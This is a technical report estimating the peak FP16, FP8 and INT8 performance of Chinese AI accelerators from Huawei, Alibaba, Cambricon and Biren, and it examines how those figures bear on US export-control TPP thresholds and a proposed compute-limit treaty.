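The number format has a larger effect on comparisons with Nvidia's current chips. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and the 950 at 2, so the B300 is 6.75 times faster. It is 8.6 times faster than the 28-core bin. In dense FP16, the B300's peak is about 2.25 PFLOPS, only 4.1 times that of the 36-core 950DT, because Nvidia increased FP4 throughput more than FP16 throughput. Epoch AI estimates a smaller gap per dollar, 3.4 times, but assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT.

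By these measures the 950 is also slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. The 910C's stated peak is 752 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,504 TOPS in INT8, while the best 950 reaches 547 and 1,034. The 950 has smaller compute dies, fewer cores and a lower clock. Its advantage is that it supports formats the 910C lacks, such as MXFP4. A model that runs well in MXFP4 can use up to 2,007 TFLOPS, a third more than the 910C's INT8 peak, but one that needs 16-bit arithmetic would run slower than on the 910C.

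### Measurements of shipped chips

Shan and Patel counted 56 active vector units from timing tests on a 950PR, which matches the white paper's 28-core bin. This is the best outside evidence on the 950's hardware, and it is better confirmation than the sample output in Huawei's manual because it does not depend on Huawei's own count.

Results from complete AI models reveal less about the peak. *用昇腾950DT跑批量AI绘图，实际效率高不高啊？* (选购思维课, 2026), a post about image generation on the Chinese portal Sina, reports a result it attributes to DeepSeek's DeepInfer software, in which a 950DT writing replies reached 42% of the throughput of an Nvidia SM100 chip, the type used in data-centre Blackwell GPUs. The post is second-hand, so the figure is tentative. Taking 42% of Blackwell's dense FP16 peak of 2,250 TFLOPS would give the 950DT 945 TFLOPS, over 70% above its highest published peak.

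Memory bandwidth probably explains the 42% result. The 950DT has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second against 8, but only 19% to 24% of its FP16 peak. That result is much closer to the bandwidth ratio, as expected when a chip is generating text. The test conditions also made memory matter more than arithmetic, because prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens and the system could reuse stored results for 97.2% of those tokens.

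According to the same post, the 950DT delivers 80% to 90% of an H200's performance overall. This range can't describe peak arithmetic either, because the H200 has the same peaks as the H100, and the best 950DT reaches only 55% of them in FP16.

### Revised plans for the Ascend 960

Xu's 2025 roadmap listed a single Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4. In September 2026 Huawei split it into a 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, and a 960PR, due in the third. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second. That is 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth, whereas Xu had promised to double it.

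The arithmetic peaks are less clear. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the 960PR's FP4 performance was double what had been expected, which would make it about 8 PFLOPS. Huawei announced 16 EFLOPS in FP4 for the Atlas 960E, a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s, or only 3.9 PFLOPS per chip. Both figures can be right if the system total is for 960DT chips.

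According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the compute dies of the 950 and 960 on the same process, so Huawei has to get most of the improvement from larger dies or from more dies per package. The 950 is a reason to treat the 960's round numbers as the peak of the best bin. If the 960's smaller bins fall short by the same proportions as the 950's, many of the chips customers receive would reach 1.6 to 1.84 PFLOPS in FP8 instead of the promised 2 PFLOPS.

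## Alibaba, Cambricon and Biren: chips known from broadcasts, leaks and revised claims

Huawei has published most of the terms needed to calculate its chips' peaks, though they are often scattered across sources, but three other Chinese makers present different problems. Alibaba has announced three generations of accelerators without giving a clear peak for any of them. Cambricon documented its older chips well but not its recent ones. Biren advertised a very high peak in 2022, then changed part of its chip's specification within weeks of new US export controls.

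### A chart on state television

On 16 September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed China's premier, Li Qiang, visiting a China Unicom data centre in Qinghai. The footage included a chart comparing the PPU, an accelerator from Alibaba's chip-design unit T-Head, with Nvidia's A800 and H20, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Biren's 104P. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo*, the PPU has 96 gigabytes of HBM2e memory, a 700 gigabyte-per-second connection to other chips, and a board power of 400 watts. EEFocus' *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”,央视曝光平头哥、华为追平英伟达* (2025) compares the chips in the chart by memory size, memory type and connection speed. Neither article gives a peak throughput for the PPU.

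Tom's Hardware wrote that the chart implied equal performance for the PPU and the H20. The two are fairly close on the listed quantities, since the H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory and its connection runs at 900 gigabytes per second. But these quantities don't determine how fast a chip does arithmetic. The A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, has less memory and a slower connection than the H20, yet its FP16 peak is 312 TFLOPS, compared with 148 for the H20.

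Many articles then repeated the figures. TrendForce relayed a report that added a manufacturing process, "domestic 7nm", but no die area. 21CTO's *Alibaba's PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800* gives the chip's server connection as "PCIe 5.0×15". The number after the × is the number of data lanes, normally 16 for accelerator cards, so "×15" is almost certainly a typo. Such errors help trace sources, because two articles that both have "×15" probably copied it from the same place.

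T-Head listed the chip on its website as the Zhenwu 810E on 29 January 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) identified it as the PPU shown in the broadcast. The website gives the same memory size and connection speed as the broadcast. At least six articles repeat these two figures, but their only original sources are the CCTV chart and T-Head's website. These two sources are probably not independent, since CCTV is unlikely to have measured the chip itself.

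The claim that the 810E matches the H20 has a weaker source. Huanqiu's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面* attributes it to unnamed industry insiders who compared "key parameters" and ranked the chip above the A800 and level with the H20. Their ranking fits the memory sizes in the chart, but it cannot refer to peak arithmetic, because a chip that matched the H20 in FP16 would have less than half the A800's peak.

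### "Three times the performance"

T-Head announced a successor, the Zhenwu M890, on 20 May 2026. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports that it has three times the performance of the 810E, but doesn't give the number format for the comparison. The industry analyst Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, lists the M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16 without naming a source. If both reports are correct and the threefold comparison also refers to FP16, the 810E has a peak of 200 TFLOPS, between those of the H20 and the A800.

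There are reasons to doubt both statements. Peddie also writes that T-Head had already shipped 560,000 M890s, whereas Wccftech gives about 560,000 as the total for all Zhenwu chips to date. Wccftech's version is much more plausible, because the M890 was announced that day. But Wccftech claims in its headline that the M890 has three times the performance of the H20, while the roadmap in its article lists the 810E as the baseline. A reader who relied on the headline would calculate 444 TFLOPS for the M890, a quarter below Peddie's figure.

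The missing number format is a bigger problem because T-Head might have compared the M890's 8-bit rate with the 810E's 16-bit rate. If it did, and the M890 runs 8-bit numbers at twice its FP16 rate, the 810E's FP16 peak would be 400 TFLOPS instead of 200. Most of the 560,000 chips were probably 810Es, so their total computing power would equal that of about 113,000 H100s at the lower peak and 226,000 at the higher one.

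In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced the Zhenwu V900 and called it the most powerful AI chip in China, with three times the performance of the M890. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports that T-Head's specification sheet lists 216 gigabytes of memory, 1,200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between chips, and native support for formats from FP32 to FP4. But Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, notes that even a theoretical peak is hard to find. Tripling Peddie's figure for the M890 gives 1.8 PFLOPS in FP16. If Wu was comparing the V900's FP8 rate with the M890's FP16 rate, the V900's FP16 peak would be about 0.9 PFLOPS. Both figures are above the 0.75 PFLOPS of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so Wu's claim could be true either way.

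### Clues in Alibaba's cloud manuals

Alibaba rents out the 810E through its cloud service, so it publishes manuals for the chip's users. Alibaba Cloud's *设备管理工具PPU-SMI (v2.1)* describes a program that displays the state of each PPU. One sample screen shows a maximum core clock of 1,700 MHz and another shows settings up to 2,100 MHz, but neither names the 810E.

A third sample hints at the number of cores. It shows a chip divided into partitions for different users. One partition has 64 cores and a quarter of the chip's memory, and another has 32 cores and an eighth. If the chip's cores are divided in the same proportions as its memory, it has 256. At 1.7 GHz, the FP16 peak would depend on how many operations each core performs per cycle, which the manual does not give. Trying three powers of two gives a wide range:

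| Basis | Implied FP16 peak of the 810E |
|---|---|
| 256 cores, 256 operations per cycle | 111 TFLOPS |
| 256 cores, 512 operations per cycle | 223 TFLOPS |
| 256 cores, 1,024 operations per cycle | 446 TFLOPS |
| A third of the M890's FP16 peak | 200 TFLOPS |
| A third of the M890's 8-bit peak | 400 TFLOPS |

The second and fourth rows are only 11% apart, but this is weak support for a peak near 200 TFLOPS, because one of three widely spaced guesses was likely to fall close to one of the other estimates. The sample may not describe the 810E. It shows a chip with about 131 gigabytes of memory and a power limit of 200 watts, and is dated 7 September 2022, a month before the US introduced its export controls. In November, TechNode (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that Alibaba was redesigning a chip to reduce its performance. The chip in the sample could therefore be an earlier and faster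 design than the one Alibaba later sold.

Alibaba Cloud has also published a speed test in its *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, where a sample program multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices of 8-bit integers in 3.46 milliseconds, or 39.75 TOPS. This is only 6% of the A100's INT8 peak of 624 TOPS, too low to be a useful lower bound on the PPU's peak. The program is a teaching example that Nvidia wrote for its own GPUs. For full speed, the guide recommends Alibaba's version of a matrix library, which uses the PPU's own matrix instructions. One such instruction multiplies a 16×32 block by a 32×16 block, but the guide doesn't give the number of cycles this takes.

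Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* describe running DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on PPUs in INT8. DeepSeek published those models in FP8, so the conversion suggests that the 810E has no FP8 circuits, and any "8-bit peak" for it is probably an INT8 figure. It is not known whether T-Head counts dense or sparse operations for any of its chips.

Someone who rents an 810E could resolve much of this uncertainty. According to Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note*, the chip normally varies its clock between 200 MHz and an unstated maximum, but users can lock it at one frequency. The software also reports how busy the matrix units are. A tester could run large matrix multiplications at a fixed clock and divide the measured speed by that utilisation to estimate the peak. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that T-Head open-sourced its chip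 software in July 2026. That code might list core counts, as Huawei's software does.

In early 2026, Alibaba was also preparing to spin off T-Head, according to Caixin Global. A listing prospectus might include the first official peak specifications.

### Cambricon: good records for the wrong chips

No established source appears to give peak specifications for Cambricon's MLU590 or its successor. The company's older chips are better documented and offer examples of usable specifications.

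Cambricon's manual for the MLU270, an inference card, is publicly available through a filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that checks electronic equipment for radio interference. It gives the clock, the precision and the counting method together:

| Card | Clock | INT8 peak | Operations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLU270-X5 | 1.00 GHz | 128 TOPS, dense | 128,000 |
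| MLU270-X5K and XV5K | 1.25 GHz | 160 TOPS, dense | 128,000 |

The last column, peak divided by clock, is the same for all the cards, so the 25% difference in their peaks comes entirely from the clock. The true number of operations per cycle may be 131,072, a power of two, which would make the peaks 131 and 164 TOPS. Huawei apparently rounded the first Ascend 910's peak down in the same way.

The older MLU100 has two operating modes with different peaks. WikiChip Fuse's *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator* lists a balanced mode at 1 GHz and 80 watts, and a high-performance mode at 1.3 GHz and 110 watts. The balanced mode peaks at 128 TOPS in INT8 and 64 TFLOPS in FP16, and the high-performance mode at 166.4 TOPS and 83.2 TFLOPS. An article that gave only "166 TOPS, 80 watts" would combine the speed of one mode with the power of the other and overstate the high-performance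 mode's efficiency by 38%.

The MLU100 and the MLU270 both have an INT8 peak of 128 TOPS at 1 GHz, but only the MLU270's figure is marked as dense, so the chips may not be equally fast. The manual lists FP16 among the MLU270's formats but gives no peak for it. The MLU100's FP16 peak is half its INT8 peak. If Cambricon kept that ratio, the MLU270's FP16 peak would be 64 TFLOPS.

None of this is enough for an estimate for the MLU590. An analyst would need its core count, clock or die area, and could not assume that its cores do as much work per cycle as those in chips several years older.

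### Biren's BR100 before and after the controls

Biren, a start-up founded in 2019, presented the BR100 in August 2022. The chip has two compute dies in one package, made on TSMC's 7 nm process. Wccftech reproduced the company's table of peaks: 256 TFLOPS in FP32, 512 in Biren's own TF32+ format, 1,024 in BF16, and 2,048 TOPS in INT8. The BF16 figure is slightly above the H100's dense peak of 989 TFLOPS. The table doesn't specify whether Biren's figures are dense or sparse, and it omits the clock rate.

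SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* describes these peaks as based on an assumed clock of 1 GHz.

On 7 October 2022 the US introduced controls that covered a chip only if both its arithmetic performance and its connection speed reached certain thresholds. The connection threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Biren then changed the published connection speed. According to SemiAnalysis, it reduced the number of BLinks, the connections between BR100s, from eight to seven. Each carries 64 gigabytes per second, and the connection to the server adds 128:

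| Connections counted | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLinks only | 512 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| BLinks and server connection | 640 GB/s | 576 GB/s |
| Also the connection between the two dies | 1,536 GB/s | 1,472 GB/s |

The middle row matches the change from 640 to 576 that TechNode reported, citing the Financial Times. An engineer at Biren told the newspaper that "there are several ways" to calculate the transfer rate, and the table shows how much the result depends on the method. SemiAnalysis objected that the rules did not make clear whether to count the connection between the dies. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) describes the BR100's internal network as running across both dies, so this connection is internal to the chip and removing a BLink would not affect it.

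Neither SemiAnalysis nor TechNode reports a change to the existing chip's peak arithmetic performance. The evidence suggests that its silicon also stayed the same. Biren updated its website within about a month of the new rules, which is too little time to design and manufacture a new chip. Before the rules, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight links. Biren could have disabled the eighth link in firmware, permanently cut a circuit, or changed only the description. SemiAnalysis thought the US government would have no way to check.

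TechNode reported that Biren had separately begun redesigning its chips to reduce their performance and hoped TSMC would manufacture the new versions. A lower peak for a later Biren chip therefore does not necessarily mean that Biren had overstated the original BR100's peak. The incentive to remove links ended in 2023, when the US dropped connection speed from the test, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023).

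News reports were unreliable on whether the BR100 was legal to make. eeNews Analog's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* cites Bloomberg's report that TSMC had stopped production. Shortly before, another report had said that TSMC and Biren considered the chip below the thresholds. SemiAnalysis traced both reports to Bloomberg, where each relied on a single source, and called the earlier one false.

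The BR104 has one die instead of two, and Biren gave it half the performance of the BR100, so its BF16 peak should be 512 TFLOPS. EvoKernel's *壁仞 BR104* lists 128 TFLOPS and labels it a vendor claim. Someone may have copied the FP32 figure into the BF16 row, since half of the BR100's FP32 peak is 128 TFLOPS. But EvoKernel also lists the chip as a 2023 product, so the entry could describe a slower version from after the export controls.

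### Estimating the BR100 from its die area

When a maker gives no peak, an analyst who knows the die area and manufacturing process can estimate it by scaling from a documented chip. The BR100 is a good test of this method because Biren did publish a peak. Huanqiu reports that the chip's two dies together have about 1,000 mm² of silicon and 77 billion transistors.

The first Ascend 910 is a reasonable starting point because TSMC made it on a 7 nm process too. For a low estimate, we can take its slowest known peak, 256 TFLOPS, and count both the compute die and the input-output die, 624 mm² in total:

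256 TFLOPS ÷ 624 mm² × 1,000 mm² ≈ 410 TFLOPS

For a high estimate, we can take the fastest version, at 320 TFLOPS, and count only the compute die:

320 TFLOPS ÷ 456 mm² × 1,000 mm² ≈ 702 TFLOPS

The high estimate is 1.7 times the low one, and Biren's 1,024 TFLOPS is outside the range, 46% above the top. Other starting points give quite different results:

| Scaled from | Estimated 16-bit peak of the BR100 | Compared with Biren's figure |
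|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, by area (low) | 410 TFLOPS | 60% too low |
| Ascend 910, by area (high) | 702 TFLOPS | 31% too low |
| One Ascend 910C die, by transistors | 546 TFLOPS | 47% too low |
| H100, by area | 1,215 TFLOPS | 19% too high |
| H100, by transistors | 952 TFLOPS | 7% too low |

The H100's die is 814 mm² and has 80 billion transistors. TSMC makes it on a newer process that fits more transistors into each square millimetre, so scaling by area should overestimate a 7 nm chip. Scaling by transistor count corrects for some of this. The close match in the last row is still partly luck, because the same method gives a result 47% too low for the 910C die.

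These estimates vary so much because designers divide silicon differently between matrix units, memory and other circuits. Biren may have given more of its area to matrix units than Huawei did. The 1,024 TFLOPS may also be a sparse figure. The dense peak would then be 512 TFLOPS, which is within the range scaled from the Ascend 910, but this doesn't prove that Biren counted this way. A measurement above 512 TFLOPS with dense matrices would rule out the sparse explanation.

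## Peak figures in export rules and proposed compute agreements

Biren lowered its chip's published connection speed in 2022, when that speed was a criterion in US export rules. Since November 2023 the criteria have been peak arithmetic performance and die area, so a Huawei chip's legal status could in principle depend on how a dispute over its peak is resolved. Some researchers also want a treaty that would limit computing power in H100-equivalents, which express it relative to that of one Nvidia H100. Disagreements of a few per cent rarely matter under either kind of rule, but an error of a factor of two can double the computing power a treaty allows.

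### How the US rules measure a chip

Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, in the US Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the entry's original criteria with simpler ones. The full entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

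**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length of the inputs**

The factor of 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the peak in TFLOPS or TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. Only dense peaks count, so the TPP of the H100 in FP16 is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The FP8 peak is twice as high, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same.

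When a chip's formats give different TPP values, the highest one counts. The best Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,752 in FP16 (547 × 16) and 8,028 in MXFP4 (2,007 × 4), so the FP16 value counts, although Huawei advertises the chip's MXFP4 peak. For Nvidia's B300, the FP4 value counts, because it is 54,000, compared with 36,000 in FP16.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised type that advanced chips use, and leaves out memory. Cutting a die in half would halve its TPP but leave its density unchanged, so a maker can't escape this test just by selling smaller chips in larger numbers, unless each one falls below a TPP of 1,600. The entry has four thresholds:

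| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips in either class need a licence for export to China. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

Nvidia's H20 shows how close to an export threshold a maker can design a chip. Its usual FP16 figure of 148 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. If it has the H100's die area of 814 mm², its density is 2.9, also below the relevant limit of 3.2. Another 2 TFLOPS would have put it in 3A090.b. An outside estimate with a 5% error could not have established which side of the TPP threshold it was on. The US government later banned the H20 anyway, as Patel and colleagues mention.

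### The 910B3 and the 4,800 threshold

The rules can also cover chips made abroad with US technology, so the classification of Huawei's chips matters to any foundry or dealer that handles them. The 910B3's two published peaks fall on opposite sides of the 4,800 threshold (using unrounded figures):

- Without vector units: 294.9 × 16 ≈ 4,719
- With vector units: 313.3 × 16 ≈ 5,014

The entry's wording supports the higher figure. Exporters have to add up the TPP of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", and a vector unit can perform multiply-accumulates. They also have to use the highest rate theoretically possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumes this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims, and Huawei's own figure is 313.

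In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security seems to accept TPP figures for matrix units alone. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some exports to China and named AMD's MI325X as a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The MI325X has the same dense FP16 peak as the MI300X, 1,307 TFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 20,912. This is only 0.4% below the limit, so almost any contribution from the vector units would put the chip over it. Counting vector units would also put the H20 over its threshold, because the chip is only 32 below the line and each TFLOPS of 32-bit arithmetic adds 32 to the TPP. Applying the same matrix-only method to Huawei's chip gives 4,719.

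The question does not affect the 910B3's classification if the chip uses the 666 mm² die in the published photographs. Its density is then 7.1 without the vector units and 7.5 with them, and both figures exceed the 5.92 threshold that puts it in 3A090.a. To fall below that threshold at the lower TPP, the chip would need at least 797 mm² of logic, which a second logic die in the package could provide. If that die were the size of the first Ascend 910's input-output die (168 mm²), the density would be 5.66 and the chip would move to 3A090.b, though exporting it to China would still need a licence.

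The slower 910B4 comes closer to a real dispute. Some Huawei documents list its clock as 1.5 GHz, which gives a matrix-only peak of 246 TFLOPS and a density just under the threshold:

| Chip and counting method | FP16 peak | TPP | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B4 at 1.5 GHz, matrix units only | 246 TFLOPS | 3,932 | 5.91 | 3A090.b |
| 910B4, Huawei's stated peak | 280 TFLOPS | 4,480 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |
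| 910B3, matrix units only | 295 TFLOPS | 4,719 | 7.1 | 3A090.a |
| 910B3, with vector units | 313 TFLOPS | 5,014 | 7.5 | 3A090.a |
| 910C, Huawei's engineers | 752 TFLOPS | 12,032 | 9.0 | 3A090.a |
| 910C, highest estimate | 800 TFLOPS | 12,800 | 9.6 | 3A090.a |

The first row is an unlikely reading because it combines the lower of two documented clocks with the lower of two counting methods. Still, a die 2 mm² smaller would move it into 3A090.a, which shows that die area needs to be as accurate as the peak when a chip is near a density threshold.

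The dispute over the 910C's peak doesn't affect whether the chip exceeds the 4,800 TPP threshold. Every published peak gives a TPP more than twice that, and even mistaking one die for the whole package would give 6,016.

The rules are harder to apply to less documented chips. Estimates for Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E range from 111 to 446 TFLOPS, or a TPP of 1,776 to 7,136. At the middle estimate of 200 TFLOPS, the TPP is 3,200, and the chip's class would depend on its die area, which nobody has published. A die smaller than about 540 mm² would put the chip in 3A090.a.

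### What happens when there is no datasheet

The US rules deal with missing specifications by reversing the burden of proof. Since January 2025, a foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The rule came three months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei 910B.

A company can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or another statement of TPP and performance density, but only if it comes from a chip designer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved or authorised. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval (BIS, 2026).

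The alternative is a transistor count, which a foundry can estimate without knowing the chip's design by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry or an approved company packages it in a permitted country, the presumption no longer applies. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The estimate can be well above the true count, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also allows companies to use the design files in close cases.

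This test would have worked on Huawei's chips. The 910C's compute die has about 53 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware, so a package with even one of these dies is far over the limit. TSMC could have applied the test without knowing the core count, the clock speed or the customer behind the order. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

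The same rule introduced a limit on total computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, or several linked ones, will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Previously, the export rules largely did not cover renting out chips remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

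A customer could have access to 757 H100s without exceeding 12,000,000 TPP. For B300s, the limit would be 222 if their FP4 peak counts, as the instruction to use the highest TPP implies, or 333 if a data centre operator mistakenly used FP16. Nvidia's specifications are public, so this 50% difference comes entirely from the choice of number format. It is much larger than the gap between any two published peaks for the 910C package.

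### A treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to current, safe applications. The United States and China would sign first and other countries later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers similar language as an illustration for governments.

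MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement under which countries would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. In 2025 that much hardware cost roughly $500,000, about as much as a well-funded university laboratory might have. Training runs above 10²² total floating-point operations would need monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Post-training, the further training after a model's main run, would have a lower cap of 10²³ operations.

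The two kinds of limit depend on each other. Sixteen H100s have a combined dense FP16 peak of 15,832 TFLOPS. Even at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The cluster limit therefore makes an illegal run slow at any site small enough to escape monitoring. If a counting mistake allowed twice as much hardware, the 10²⁴-operation run would take one year instead of two.

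The summary describes the unit only as a comparison with the H100. To apply it to other chips, inspectors would need to know which version of the H100 to use, which number format, and whether the peak is dense or sparse. The next table shows how many 910Cs a site could hold without monitoring under different assumptions. The first three rows use the dense FP16 peak of the H100 SXM, and the mistakes below them start from 752 TFLOPS for the 910C:

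| Assumption | 910Cs allowed |
|---|---|
| 910C at 708 TFLOPS | 22 |
| 910C at 752 TFLOPS | 21 |
| 910C at 800 TFLOPS | 19 |
| H100 plug-in card used as the unit | 16 |
| 910C's INT8 peak read as FP16 | 10 |
| H100's sparse peak used as the unit | 42 |
| Peak of one 910C die used for the whole package | 42 |

The genuine disagreement about the 910C's peak changes the number of chips a site could hold by three at most. This difference would rarely matter, because Huawei sells the chips in servers of eight. Across all the published peaks, two servers come to between 11 and 13 H100-equivalents, which is within the limit, and three come to between 17 and 20, which exceeds it. Either of the last two mistakes in the table would allow a site to hold five servers.

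For the Zhenwu 810E, the treaty's limit would be anywhere from 35 to 142 chips, depending on which public estimate is used. An inspector with only those estimates could not tell whether a room with 100 of the chips was over the limit.

A site could hold seven B300s if the treaty compared chips in dense FP16, but only four if it used each chip's highest TPP at any precision, as the US export rules do. Negotiators could easily overlook this choice, because both methods give the same value for the H100.

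### National totals and production counts

A treaty would also need estimates of how much computing power each country has, because inspectors could not otherwise tell whether a country had declared all its chips. One million 910Cs are equivalent to 760,000 H100s if each 910C has a peak of 752 TFLOPS, and to about 808,500 if the peak is 800 TFLOPS. The difference of 48,500 H100-equivalents is 3,000 times the proposed cluster limit, but it comes from the peak assumed for chips already in the count, so both sides could remove it by agreeing on a figure.

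The number of chips is far less certain. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 is four times a reported figure of 200,000, which they rejected. Epoch AI also puts the 2025 total at 800,000, though the two estimates may share sources. At 752 TFLOPS per chip, the 605,000 chips between the low and high figures would equal about 460,000 H100s. (The true gap is smaller, since not all of them were 910Cs.)

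Forecasts for 2026 varied even more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, assuming no smuggling. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is much higher mainly because it includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory and 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in volume. Huawei's choice of memory therefore affected the total much more than any uncertainty about the chips' arithmetic performance.

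When two independent estimates are multiplied, the relative error of the result is the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors. If the chip count could be off by 50% and the peak per chip by 6%, the national total could be off by about 50.4%. Knowing the peak exactly would only reduce that to 50%, so an intelligence agency that wants a better total should focus on counting chips.

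Inspectors at a single site can count the chips exactly, so the main source of error is the peak figure they assign to each chip.

### Are estimates good enough for a treaty?

Using estimates is easiest to justify where there is plenty of evidence. For the 910C, two teams of Huawei engineers, an outside laboratory and several analysts published figures within 14% of each other. If the parties to a treaty agreed to count only the matrix units, the range would shrink from 708–805 TFLOPS to 708–758. The remaining 7% spread comes from differences in the core count and the clock, and a test could determine both.

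Greater precision would add little, because the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a judgment about how much hardware is safe, and a limit of 15 or 17 would serve the same purpose. If the parties worry about errors, they can lower the limit by 10% and accept that some harmless clusters will need monitoring.

This argument assumes that makers will keep behaving as they do now. Most of the evidence about Huawei's chips comes from documents the company wrote for customers and programmers when it had little to gain by understating the chips' performance. Under a treaty, a lower peak would let a country keep more chips outside monitored facilities. The H20 and Biren's missing link show how quickly a published specification can move towards a legal limit. Huawei could also stop publishing the kind of documents that make outsiders confident about the 910C as soon as those documents had legal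 consequences.

Bins give a country an easy way to understate its hardware. A country could declare its 910Bs as 20-core chips when all 25 cores were active, which would hide a fifth of the true peak. If firmware alone disables the extra cores, the chips could have 20 active cores during an inspection and 25 a week later. Raising the clock in firmware after the inspection would have a similar effect.

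Figures that seem independent may also share one source, as the 780 and 781 TFLOPS estimates for the 910C probably do. A government that relies on leaks or secret intelligence may also be unable to show the other side in a dispute how it reached its figure. Under the draft, a country has five days to answer an inquiry. A confirmed violation could lead to sanctions or, in extreme cases, a military strike, and a contested estimate of a chip's clock rate would be a poor basis for either.

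Peak arithmetic may also not be the right quantity to limit. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from TPP and cautions that the unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a site could hold 106 H20s. Together they would have about 10 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.3 terabytes for sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s, and could be very useful for running large models. The US rule of January 2026 partly addresses this by also limiting memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second per chip.

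Estimates are generally good enough to set a limit, plan inspections and notice a suspicious declaration, but not to prove a violation close to a threshold. For chips like the 810E, they are not even good enough to set the number of chips a site may hold.

### Checking a declared specification

A treaty could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring countries to declare their chips' specifications and let inspectors test them. The US already has a similar requirement for exports. Under the January 2026 policy, a company that wants to sell chips such as the H200 to China has to state their TPP, memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. It also has to explain any change in the specification since launch or since earlier shipments. Biren would have had to explain its missing link if this policy had applied to its chips.

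An independent laboratory then checks every shipment before it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose and test a representative sample. If 5% of the chips in a large shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 1% were faster, the laboratory would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. A sample chosen by the exporter would give no such assurance, since the exporter could leave out the faster chips.

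The laboratory has to confirm that each value is at or below the declared one, which is harder than it sounds. A speed test gives only a lower bound, so a 910C that reaches 614 TFLOPS might have a peak of 708 or 900. To rule out the higher figure, the laboratory needs separate limits on the terms of the formula:

| Term | How to find an upper limit |
|---|---|
| Cores | Count those visible on an opened die |
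| Operations per core per cycle | Time the matrix instructions at a known clock |
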